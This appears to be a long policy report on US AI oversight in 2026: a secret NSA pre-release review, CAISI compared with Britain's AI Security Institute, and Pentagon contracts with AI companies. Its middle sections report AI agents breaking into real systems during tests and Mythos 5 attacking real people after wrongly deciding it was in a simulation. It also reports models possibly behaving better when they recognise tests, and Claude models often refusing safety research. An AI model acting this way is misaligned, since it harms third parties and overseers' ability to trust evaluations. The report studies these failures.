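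Hiding the benchmark makes sense because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and attackers could learn what the government finds most worrying. Publishing how long a review can last or how a business becomes a trusted partner poses much less obvious danger.

The index also lists a draft of the executive order dated May 24, three days after the canceled signing. Comparing it with the text Trump signed nine days later would show what changed in the final negotiations. Emails about the changes would be more useful because they might show who asked for each one.

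### A response to a real danger

The government had good reason to act quickly. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match it and Chinese developers were trying to catch up, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). If hospitals and utilities can use such a model to find and fix their flaws before criminals have it, a month of early access could prevent a great deal of harm.

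Supporters can also argue that the NSA is the obvious agency to judge such models, because it knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian office. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and a voluntary arrangement was the quickest alternative. Events over the summer strengthened their case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. The government also lifted its restrictions within weeks, which officials mainly trying to gain control of the industry would be unlikely to do.

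Even the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and harsh critic of the framework, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

This argument justifies early access for defenders and a classified benchmark, but it is a weaker justification for hiding the rest of the framework or making companies guess whether a release will trigger a 90-minute deadline.

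### A licensing power without limits

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now has most of the power of a licensing agency without any of its restraints. It writes, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one". Officials set the standard, influence who gets a model early and, in practice, decide when the public can have it. They don't need a legal power to refuse permission if every company expects an export ban for ignoring a request.

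People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. R Street's Adam Thierer, quoted by Nolan, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

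Officials could easily hide favoritism under this arrangement. The Center for American Progress imagines them making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Responsibility would also be hard to assign because, according to 高, the national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries share the lead.

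All three examples are hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that officials have done any of these things. The June restrictions affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which counts somewhat against the idea that the whole system is a way to punish Anthropic. But the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The criteria and the partners are secret, so outsiders would probably not notice if officials began to favor some companies.

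### A partnership that strengthens both sides

Just Security argues that the government's gain need not be the industry's loss. It borrows the idea of a chokepoint from political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states use control of a crucial point in a network, such as a payment system, to decide who else can use it. Early access to frontier models could become such a chokepoint, with the White House and a few developers controlling it together.

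The White House could then reward its allies with access and exclude others. The developers would get the government's help in protecting their lead. They would also gain some of its legitimacy, since a model looks safer once officials have examined it. A large company that trusts its connections may prefer this to a statute because it can negotiate with officials case by case. Within a day of the signing, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves to become trusted partners.

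Just Security's analysis, written soon after the signing, doesn't discuss the export controls, but it anticipated much of what followed. A small group of large companies got to see the rules, and in both June cases access went first to trusted partners whose names the public never learned.

The argument explains the treatment of Anthropic less well. Anthropic was about as much of an insider as an AI company could be, yet it lost its two best products in an afternoon. A defender could answer that a chokepoint is useful for punishing companies as well as rewarding them, and that each punishment makes the others more eager to cooperate. That may be right, but an argument that can explain both favors and punishments needs other evidence, such as proof that the companies got something in return for cooperating.

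### Whether the two pressures cancel out

If the two kinds of pressure balanced, companies would stop security agencies from taking too much control, and the agencies would stop companies from releasing dangerous models.

The length of the review seems to have been a compromise. The May draft allowed 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the result was 30. The limits on employees' use of their own companies' models also suggest that officials insisted on terms the companies disliked. When the two sides want opposite things, the public may well get a better rule than either would have written alone.

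The interests of companies and officials don't always conflict, though. A formal license usually comes with published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. The signed order doesn't require companies to get a license, and under its closing provisions it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Companies therefore avoid a legal duty, and officials keep their discretion. Trump could hardly have created a full licensing system without Congress, so the companies didn't give up safeguards in exchange that were about to exist, but neither side's pressure helped to create them.

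Each pressure can also strengthen the other. After June 12, every developer had more reason to stay close to the officials who could shut down its products. Those officials could now offer benefits such as early knowledge of the rules or a quick clearance. A company that gives the NSA generous access might get leniency about its model's faults in return. Smaller developers can't make such trades if they don't know the terms.

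On the evidence so far, the pressures probably offset each other on how long and strict the review is, but reinforce each other on secrecy and insider advantages. The evidence for reinforcement is mostly about motives and opportunities, and no document yet shows a trade of leniency for access. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed the government's June interventions themselves, which they might not have done if they were comfortable with a secret partnership.

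The text of the framework could settle much of this. The table lists the terms that would be most informative.

| Undisclosed term | Suggests that the pressures offset each other | Suggests that they reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the 30 days | The developer can release the model without anyone's approval | Officials can extend the review or must clear the release |
| The government's use of the model | Officials can only test it, and must report the flaws they find for repair | The NSA can use the model, or keep the flaws, for its own operations |
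| Trusted partners | Written criteria, open to small companies and rivals, with a time limit | The developer and officials choose freely, for as long as they like |
| Which models are covered | One definition for every developer, with reasons for each decision | Undefined terms that officials apply case by case |
| Benefits of taking part | None beyond the review itself | Protection from orders like the one of June 12, or a lighter review |

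The rules on the government's use of a model matter most for capture by agencies. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use but leaves the details to the framework. Because the NSA also breaks into networks, a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it even if nobody repairs them. A 30-day review mainly serves defenders if the NSA has to report every flaw to GOLD EAGLE or the software's maker. If the NSA can keep some flaws to itself, developers are giving the agency new ways into other people's systems, possibly without knowing it.

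The benefits of taking part matter most for capture by companies. A promise of lighter treatment would give the companies that helped design the framework an advantage that their smaller rivals had no chance to ask for.

Even the full text wouldn't show how officials apply it. Investigators would need records of how long each review took, which partners got each model and what the NSA did with it. Some of these records should already exist, because the reported terms require detailed logs of everyone who has access to a model under review.

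## Government testing offices in the United States and Britain

The June order has the NSA decide which AI models the government examines before release, although the United States already had a civilian testing office, CAISI. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work. Both offices need a company's consent to test its unreleased models, and both depend on their governments for their funding and continued existence. By late 2026 the British institute was publishing detailed criticism of a partner company's model, while CAISI had no permanent director and had reportedly been told to keep its reviews private.

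### What CAISI does

No law requires a developer to let CAISI test anything. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for back doors in adversaries' models and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on test methods. CAISI's new name, CAISSI, came into use in the fall of 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports.

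Some of CAISI's duties are closer to promotion than to testing. It is "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research, and it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its staff therefore look for faults in the products of companies whose interests they also defend abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a more serious version of this conflict because it both promoted reactors and licensed them, while CAISI doesn't license anything.

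Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The staff is small but has a strong technical reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on getting models to do what people intend.

The office signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). These agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described them and gave no explanation.

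The agreements don't give CAISI a full view of the models. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies machine learning security, said that 23 of the risks his group had identified lie inside the models, where only the companies can manage them (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). CAISI has to ask a company to let it look inside its models, and the company can legally refuse.

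### The loss of three directors

Elizabeth Kelly was the office's first director when it signed its agreement with Anthropic. She stepped down shortly after Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic as its head of "beneficial deployments". There is no public evidence that she favored the company while in government. Anthropic also hired other former Biden officials, and Goldman thinks these hires may have worsened its relations with Trump's technology advisers.

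The new administration was already unenthusiastic about the office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". No one from the office attended because its staff had not been invited. The following week the administration was preparing to include the office in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the office's name and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". A NIST staff notice (2025) introduced the renamed office as industry's main contact in the government.

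In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead its AI testing office. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic, lasted four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a blander account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. Both accounts could be true, since the department could have changed its mind because the White House objected.

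The White House had some reason for concern, because Burns would have been judging the models of a company he had just left. But governments usually handle such conflicts by recusing officials from decisions about former employers, and none of the accounts mentions anyone considering that. Hostility toward Anthropic therefore probably played a part, as Transformer also reports.

His replacement, Chris Fall, came from government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director at the end of June, took over as acting director, and the department expected to announce a permanent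 director within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, when the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News.

### What CAISI still publishes

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. In November, the Associated Press went further, reporting that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research".

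The office's list of publications shows that this claim is too strong. NIST lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, both released after the reported instruction, and a joint British-American evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In October the office published voluntary advice, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), on handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. One of the ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is to "share information publicly". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) records that on November 24 the office asked for comments on draft guidance about uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using AI.

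The list has no assessments of new American models, but this gap predates the June instruction. Its last full assessment of an American model is a joint test with the British institute in December 2024, before the renaming. The instruction therefore seems mostly to have confirmed an existing habit.

A pause is defensible because a public report could tell attackers which model would help them most and could reveal something about the NSA's classified threshold. But officials finished the framework under the order at the end of July, so implementing the order becomes a weaker explanation for the pause with each month that passes. It also does not explain why CAISI could publish the cyber abilities of a Chinese model that anyone can download.

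American developers benefit from the pause in publishing because customers don't see an official account of their models' faults, but that isn't enough to show capture by companies. No public evidence suggests that a developer asked for the pause, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the office more money and support. The people known to be involved work in the White House, which can generally tell a Commerce Department office what to publish.

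White House control may since have tightened. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that CAISI was peripheral to the decision, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

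Members of both parties have objected to the office's treatment. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He praised the NSA's expertise and presented the two bodies as complementary. On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick asking him to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the agreements from the website and the block on reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna cited press reports that the White House had ousted Fall, but the Commerce Department says Fall resigned.

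Both letters relied heavily on competition with China. Budd pointed out that CAISI's published work helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer cover propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI plan had directed it to study them. Neither asked about the faults of any particular American model. Members of both parties are clearly concerned for the office, but two letters don't show that either party would support it if it published something damaging about a large American company.

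### The hiring problem

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a company that builds them. If CAISI hires them, it gets people who know where the weaknesses are likely to be, but who may still hold stock in a former employer, hope to return to it, or share its view of which dangers matter. Kwak's research on banking suggests that they would also be unusually ready to believe former colleagues. Burns's years at the companies made him a strong candidate but also an obvious target.

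An office that refuses to hire such people could instead end up like the FAA with the 737 MAX, approving what it doesn't understand and relying on the company to point out what is new. Agencies with their own technical staff will then tend to take over the work. The NSA is the most obvious candidate, but it has its own uses for what it learns about a model.

Something like this happened in 2026, although the Burns affair probably didn't cause it. Less than six weeks after his removal, the June order gave the NSA the central role in testing. The NSA might well have been given that role even if Burns had stayed, because of its expertise in hacking. Still, a stable CAISI with a respected director would have been better placed to argue for a share of the work.

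Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, this is partly because the department's duty to promote growth can conflict with safety, and the candidates include the Departments of Energy, Defense and State. The Defense Department has plenty of relevant expertise, but it buys the models CAISI tests and wants fewer limits on their use. Moving CAISI there would lower the risk of capture by industry but raise the risk of capture by the military.

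Excluding everyone who has worked at one particular company is a poor way to deal with the hiring problem. It removes expertise on that company's models and gives other researchers reason to think that a government job may depend on their employer's current standing with the president. A staff drawn from rival companies would be harder for any one company to influence.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

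Britain set up its institute in November 2023, the same month as the American one, and also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. Like CAISI, UK AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

The British institute has far more money than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer uses a larger CAISI total of $15 million and puts the British budget at almost six times that. These comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, so its budget per employee is also higher, which helps pay for computing power and salaries. It has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is a lot for the British civil service but much less than a leading AI company would pay.

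Britain has accepted the risk of hiring from the companies. Geoffrey Irving joined the institute in 2024 after leading safety research at Google DeepMind and, before that, working at OpenAI. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI and advises the prime minister on AI. Her advisory role gives the institute direct access to the head of government, but it also gives one former OpenAI employee a lot of influence. No public evidence suggests that either Irving or Leung has favored a former employer.

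The institute also has close links with British intelligence. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director, and it works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. GCHQ breaks into foreign systems as well as defending British ones, so it has an interest in what the institute learns about models that are good at hacking. Outsiders can't tell how much the institute passes on, or whether GCHQ has influenced what it tests. The institute is still quite open despite these links, whereas the American pause on publication came just as the NSA's role expanded.

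UK AISI regularly publishes research on named American models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but reported that two Claude models, one of them unreleased at the time, often refused to help with safety research. Companies also publish some of the institute's findings. The documents released with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

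All this depends on the companies' goodwill. Developers let the institute test models with some safety filters off because they treat it as a trusted partner. If a developer withdrew that permission, the institute could still test the public version, but it would learn much less about what the model can do.

### The July 2026 test

On July 28, 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AI agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organizations on the internet, and one agent had attacked a real software project. The project's maintainer stopped the attempt, and the institute found no resulting harm. Staff shut down the test within an hour of the discovery.

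The institute published UK AISI's *Incident Report* a week later. It had run the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The institute named both companies, although it relies on them for access.

In October it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a fuller investigation of why the model had behaved this way. The researchers put the model through simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed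 similar problems, though less prominently.

A developer could excuse the attack by arguing that the model thought no real people were involved, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault anyway. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but publicly disagreed about why newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training, or from newer models realizing more often that they were in a test, which would reflect much less well on Anthropic.

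Still, this was a fairly easy test of the institute's independence from Anthropic. The company cooperated and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as the institute's own investigation. Anthropic acknowledged there that Mythos 5 had taken "unsanctioned actions" that affected real people and organizations, so the institute wasn't exposing something its partner wanted to hide. A harder test would be a company asking the institute to keep quiet about a serious fault just before a profitable release. If that has happened, the public doesn't know how the institute responded.

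The institute was also frank about its own mistakes, mostly in the August report:

- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behavior began on July 25, three days before anyone noticed.
- In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits.
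- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people.

The institute could hardly have kept the incident secret, because it had to notify the website that hosted the software project and the people the agents had contacted, any of whom could have gone to the press. It also included some self-praise in the August report, such as a reference to its "strong safety practices". But it disclosed the faulty instructions, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering, when it could have described only an attack by a dangerous model. It also said it would ask METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

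The October work focused mainly on the model. This focus suits an organization whose own precautions had failed, because a badly behaved model makes the open internet connection look less important. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) partly counters this reading by accepting that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

### Why the two records differ

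| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Commerce, through NIST | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Annual funding | $10 million, plus a share of a loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Power to compel a developer | None | None |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026, who also runs NIST | Interim director from GCHQ appointed in September 2025 |
| Full assessments of American models | None published since the 2025 renaming | Published, with the models named |
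| Security agencies | Writes guidance with the NSA, which sets the threshold for review | Works with part of GCHQ |

Neither office has legal powers over developers, so such powers can't explain the difference. A statute might have better protected CAISI from its own government, but the British institute has managed without one.

Funding plausibly explains much of the difference in technical results. An office with more people and computers can test more models for longer, and will probably find more vulnerabilities. But funding doesn't explain Burns's removal, or why CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models and not of American ones, since testing either presumably costs about the same.

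Politics is a better explanation for those facts. The leading developers are mostly American. In Washington they are donors and military suppliers, and Anthropic is also opposing the administration in court. Any official finding about one of their models can help someone in a political dispute. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she feared that evaluations would become "another political tool". British ministers have less at stake in which American company looks safest. Their institute also survived a change of ruling party in 2024, whereas the American one lost its director and was renamed after the change of president in 2025.

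Britain's weaker position may make it easier for companies to be candid with its institute. A bad test result can embarrass an American company but can't keep its product off the American market, so companies risk little by giving the institute access. They also get free, skilled testing. If Parliament let the institute block releases, developers might share less with it voluntarily and lobby it much harder.

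Publication probably reinforces these differences. Researchers who want to publish have a reason to choose the British institute over a better-paid job at a company. Its public record also helps ministers defend its budget and makes it harder for them to silence the institute unnoticed. CAISI can't easily show Congress what it has achieved if most of its 40 or more evaluations stay private.

This account can only be plausible, because the two offices differ in money, politics and publication. The comparison also favors whichever office publishes more. CAISI's private work may be excellent, and companies choose which findings to mention in the documents they release with a model. The British institute may have dropped findings to please a developer or GCHQ, and the public would have no way of knowing.

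A bill before the House Science Committee could help distinguish between the explanations. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but the office would remain under the president's control. If the bill passed and CAISI still published nothing about American models, a lack of money and legal status would no longer be a convincing explanation.

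## The Pentagon's development contracts with four AI companies

The Defense Department is a customer of AI companies, whereas CAISI and its British counterpart test models that other people will use. In the summer of 2025, the department hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build military prototypes. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced that each agreement was worth up to $200 million and would produce "agentic" tools, in which a model completes a series of steps with little supervision.

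The public knew little else about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers. The news site had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government had blacked out much of the text. The rest shows that the companies agreed to advise the department on AI as well as build tools for it, and that the department could tell them much about its operations and plans.

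### What each side gives the other

All four agreements provide for sharing information. The table lists the main exchanges, with an ordinary reason for each and a way it could bias someone's judgment. The possible biases are inferences, because the papers record only what the two sides agreed to exchange.

| Exchange | Ordinary purpose | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advise on AI strategy and comment on plans for adopting AI | The department learns what is feasible | The strategy favors what the advisers sell |
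| Companies brief officials on how models perform and where the technology is going | The department avoids buying something that will soon be outdated | Flattering examples and optimistic projections encourage larger orders |
| Companies hold seminars and tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations | Staff find problems before an operation | Scenarios take for granted that the product works |
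| Companies forecast the risks of coming models | The department gets a warning | Forecasts leave out faults that would put off a buyer |
| The department shares test data for military tasks | Developers can measure what matters to the user | Developers tune their models to military tests |
| The department gives briefings on missions and threats | Engineers build something useful | Research shifts toward military problems |
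| The department shares its plans for future AI use | Companies can prepare | Companies choose research to fit expected orders, with an advantage over rivals that haven't seen the plans |

A careful buyer of an unfamiliar technology would want most of this. An officer can't write a sensible specification for a frontier model without having used one, and an engineer who has never watched an intelligence analyst work will probably build the wrong tool.

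The strategy advice seems the most open to capture by companies. Google agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI", and all four companies agreed to comment on the department's plans. A company that sells frontier models has little reason to recommend a smaller program or leaving a task to people. Federal procurement rules normally limit a company's freedom to bid for work it helped specify. But these contracts are "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most of those rules so that the department can move faster and attract companies that rarely work for it.

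Having four advisers helps the Pentagon check what each one says, because Google has an incentive to point out where OpenAI exaggerates. It doesn't help with claims that benefit all four, such as that the military should adopt AI faster. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques". It may well know things about attacks on its own systems that military intelligence doesn't, but it also sells the tools that a customer worried about such threats would buy.

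In June 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that CDAO, the office receiving the advice, had important posts empty and was rumored to be facing being cut or merged. It judged that managing the OpenAI contract helped the office's chances of survival. An office in that position is unlikely to report that the military needs less AI than the companies think.

In the other direction, the department could change a company's research without ordering anything. A company might advise on the department's strategy, see the result before most of its rivals, and assign its researchers to whatever the department expects to buy. The contracts also provide for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for uses including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". This is ordinary custom work if the refinements stay in military versions, but the public has more at stake if they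 also change the models everyone else uses. Nothing released so far shows whether they do.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic say they place on autonomous weapons, since both had agreed to build "autonomous systems" for the military. That inference is somewhat hasty, because the phrase also covers unarmed supply vehicles and software that repairs networks. A list of what the companies delivered would help settle the question. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

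The papers document the channels of influence but not their effects. They don't show what anyone said in a briefing, or whether the department bought a product or a company changed its research as a result. Drafts of the department's AI strategy from before and after the companies commented on it would be much better evidence of those effects.

### Companies that forecast the risks of their own products

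The companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of what could go wrong with the next generation of models. The reason given in the contracts is that frontier AI labs "have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wants independent assessment of AI products because she thinks companies shouldn't judge the dangers of what they sell. She told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and, where lives are at stake, a "subversion of democratic processes". She also says the companies' public forecasts offer little evidence and favor risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Concern about an arms race will presumably lead the department to buy more AI, while concern about a model that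 misidentifies targets might lead it to buy less.

The contracts' wording suggests the reply that nobody else can do this work. Only the developer knows what it is training, how its early tests went and what it plans to build next. Outside experts can't study a model that doesn't exist yet, and if the department refused to hear from the developers, it would have to guess.

This reply is convincing for future models but much less so for existing ones. UK AISI, which has no stake in sales, has found vulnerabilities in several companies' models before release. Khlaaf also points out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other organizations' computers during tests, which suggests that the companies aren't good at foreseeing such dangers. But UK AISI didn't foresee the similar incident in its own July 2026 test, so an independent evaluator with no motive to hide a danger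 can still fail to foresee it.

The department could use the companies' forecasts without trusting them. It could have each company comment on its rivals' forecasts, ask an independent body to review them all, and record which predictions came true. A company that repeatedly failed to mention faults that later caused trouble would lose credibility. The released papers show that the companies were due to provide forecasts, but they don't show what the companies predicted. Khlaaf's suspicion that the Pentagon got self-serving forecasts is therefore plausible but untested.

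### OpenAI's engineers and the redacted oversight section

In early 2026 the department negotiated follow-up agreements to put the models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without limits on certain uses, and the other three companies went ahead. The Intercept has so far received only one of these agreements, OpenAI's, dated February 27.

Under the amendment, OpenAI will place engineers with the military to help government employees install and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run US operations in each region of the world. OpenAI had already announced part of this in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which listed the engineers among the company's safeguards and said they would have security clearances, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

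An engineer working alongside officers can tell them when a task is beyond a model's abilities and may notice if someone is misusing it. But the engineer is also there to make the deployment succeed. If officers come to rely on the engineer's help, they will find it harder to change suppliers. An engineer who spends months with a command will probably start to see its problems as the ones most worth solving. OpenAI would then have a more loyal customer, and the military would have a sympathetic employee inside the company, without anyone having planned either.

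The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The heading could refer to OpenAI watching how the military uses its model, to the military watching the model, or to some joint arrangement. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing how a classified system is monitored could help someone evade the monitoring. But the government should be able to publish who does the monitoring, and whether OpenAI can suspend the service if it finds a breach, without revealing how the monitoring works.

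None of the documents The Intercept received about Google or xAI contains a section on oversight. But the government hasn't yet released the other companies' agreements for classified networks, where such a section would most likely appear, so its absence doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help decide which enemy fighters to strike first with drones, it declined. The Defense Department apparently wanted models that refuse less often. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that one of the released documents, modification P00003 of the OpenAI contract, lists among the company's deliverables the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national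 security problem sets". The modification defines these models as ones that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify the problems or which requests the models should stop refusing.

OpenAI and the department say this was a draft, but the evidence is confusing:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.
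- A separate form, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the department needed more time to investigate.
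- Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's technology chief, suggested that the document might be a draft but wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
- Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said that the document seems to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The department said more narrowly that the phrase isn't in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained it.

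Evans could well be right. Records offices do sometimes send out the wrong file, and the February 6 form could refer to an unreleased revision of P00003. Or OpenAI may have signed the clause in early February, and the February 27 amendment may then have superseded it. This would fit the form and the lawyer's first answer, but not OpenAI's statement that it never agreed. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it. The correct version of P00003 would settle whether OpenAI accepted the clause.

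According to OpenAI's own account, the department asked for models that rarely refuse. No public evidence proves that OpenAI agreed. The contract's wording also does not establish how the models behave in practice, because a company could reject the phrase and still train a military model to refuse very little, or accept it and change almost nothing.

The request can have a legitimate purpose. A model trained to keep the public from building bombs will also refuse a lot of legitimate military work, and a refusal during an operation could get someone killed. "Minimal" may have meant as few refusals as the agreed limits on use allow. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards", which is also possible. She also objects to private companies deciding what guardrails constrain a military in war, which she thinks is the state's responsibility. If she is right about that, the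 remedy for a permissive model is a public law on what the military may do with it, rather than stricter limits set by the company.

Compared with the Dual_EC_DRBG case, this is a weak example of capture by agencies. The department asked a supplier for a custom product in a contract negotiation, which is lawful, and the change would have applied only to the department's models, not to what OpenAI sells to everyone else. The case is still worrying because a change to a model's safety limits could have become a contractual duty without Congress or the public knowing. They learned of the proposal only through a lawsuit and perhaps a clerical error.

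### The May 2026 agreements with eight companies

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the morning's press release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX (which owns xAI), and that the department added Oracle hours later. The official announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives no prices and almost no terms. It says the military can put the technology to "lawful operational use" and that having several suppliers will prevent "vendor lock", the difficulty of leaving a supplier after coming to depend on it.

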